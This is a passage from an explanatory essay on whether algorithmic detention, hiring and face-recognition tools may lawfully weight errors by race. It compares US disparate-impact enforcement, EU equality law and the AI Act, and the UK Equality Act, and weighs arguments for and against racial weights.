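Banks and colleagues describe the order, the December rule and the two legal opinions. K-12 Dive reported the new enforcement plan, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) covers the June 30 decision.

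The December rule matters most for detention, because many police forces and courts receive money from the Justice Department. Since 2001, private citizens have not been able to sue over disparate impact under that part of the law, so they depended on federal agencies to enforce it.

The June 9 opinion would also make it harder to challenge hiring software. According to the Justice Department, people who sue must identify an alternative that is equally effective for the employer. That would exclude a slightly less accurate model that does much less harm.

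These changes do not repeal the statutes. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, and courts do not have to follow it. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims in housing still stands.

Some states go further than federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets criminal defendants challenge charges, convictions and sentences with statistical evidence, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. But Trump's 2025 order also told officials to explore whether federal law could override state protections against disparate impact.

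The safest design for an American agency is a single threshold, or weights based on neutral traits that it can justify without mentioning race. The agency should test for racial differences before using the model.

### The European Union

EU law comes closer to weighting errors by harm. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage," unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A claimant could argue that equal error rates cause such a disadvantage when the errors hurt one group more. The directive covers employment, welfare, and services such as loans and housing. It mostly does not cover criminal justice, so a defendant would have to rely on human rights law.

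Direct racial discrimination is much harder to justify. The directive lets member states take "positive action," meaning specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but it does not give every bank or agency a general right to do so.

The EU's Court of Justice has also been wary of automatic preferences. In 1995, it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, it accepted a similar rule that let employers consider each man's circumstances. A fixed racial threshold resembles the rule rejected in 1995. In 2011, the court also struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. This suggests that an accurate group average may not be enough to justify unequal treatment.

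Data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data, such as information about race or health. The AI Act makes an exception for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for credit scoring, welfare and some kinds of policing. Providers may use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

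The exception therefore suits testing and training, but using a different threshold for each race would require each person's race for every decision, long after the provider should have deleted the data used to correct the model.

The AI Act, passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026, as the start date for its high-risk rules, including this exception. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules until December 2, 2027, at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and policing, so providers need to check which date applies to their system. The Commission also proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

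Since February 2025, a separate ban has applied to predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. This could rule out some detention scores, however their errors are weighted.

The safest design under European law would base the weights on income or family circumstances and use sensitive data only to test the results. Even weights based on neutral criteria need a justification if they disadvantage an ethnic group.

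### The United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has similar rules on direct and indirect discrimination. An organization generally cannot justify direct discrimination by race, but it can justify direct discrimination by age if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A weight that protected young suspects because they have more years ahead of them would therefore be more likely to be lawful than a weight based on race.

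The act also permits positive action. An organization that reasonably thinks a group suffers a disadvantage connected to race may take proportionate steps to reduce it. A police force could try to defend weighting errors by race this way, but it would need evidence that the errors do more harm to that group and a reason why a neutral measure would not work. The act's rules on public functions do not cover judicial decisions, so they apply more clearly to a custody officer using a tool like Durham's than to a judge deciding bail.

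British public bodies may have to test for group differences. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. Data protection law supports such checks by allowing organizations to use racial data to monitor equality. That permission excludes decisions about particular people, so it would not cover a separate threshold for each race.

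The safest approach for face matching would be to look at the errors in each group and then choose one stricter threshold for everyone. A stricter threshold greatly reduced false matches for Black women in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, and using the same threshold for everyone would treat every search alike.

### Should the law allow racial weights?

The best argument for allowing different weights is Huq's point that a single standard for weighing harm against benefit sets a higher threshold for detaining members of a group that detention harms more. This reasoning fits the anti-subordination view of equal protection, which Banks and colleagues explain condemns racial policies that worsen a group's disadvantage, but not those meant to reduce it.

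The best argument against weighting errors by race is that it assigns each person the average harm of their group, when people should be judged by their own circumstances. Racial weights also would not always favor the disadvantaged group. American courts still use racial tables of earnings and life expectancy to calculate damages, and *Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA* reports that people of color consistently receive less as a result. A detention weight based on lost wages could repeat that pattern.

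The argument against racial weights is stronger on the present evidence. A judge who asked whether they were necessary would find that estimates of the harm are uncertain and that a race-neutral alternative, such as basing error rates on whether defendants have dependants, may work better.

This alternative leaves out harm that depends on race itself. In the New York hiring experiment, employers penalized a criminal record more heavily when the applicant was Black. Two defendants of different races with the same income and number of children could therefore lose different amounts from a wrongful detention, but a neutral rule would weight the two errors equally.
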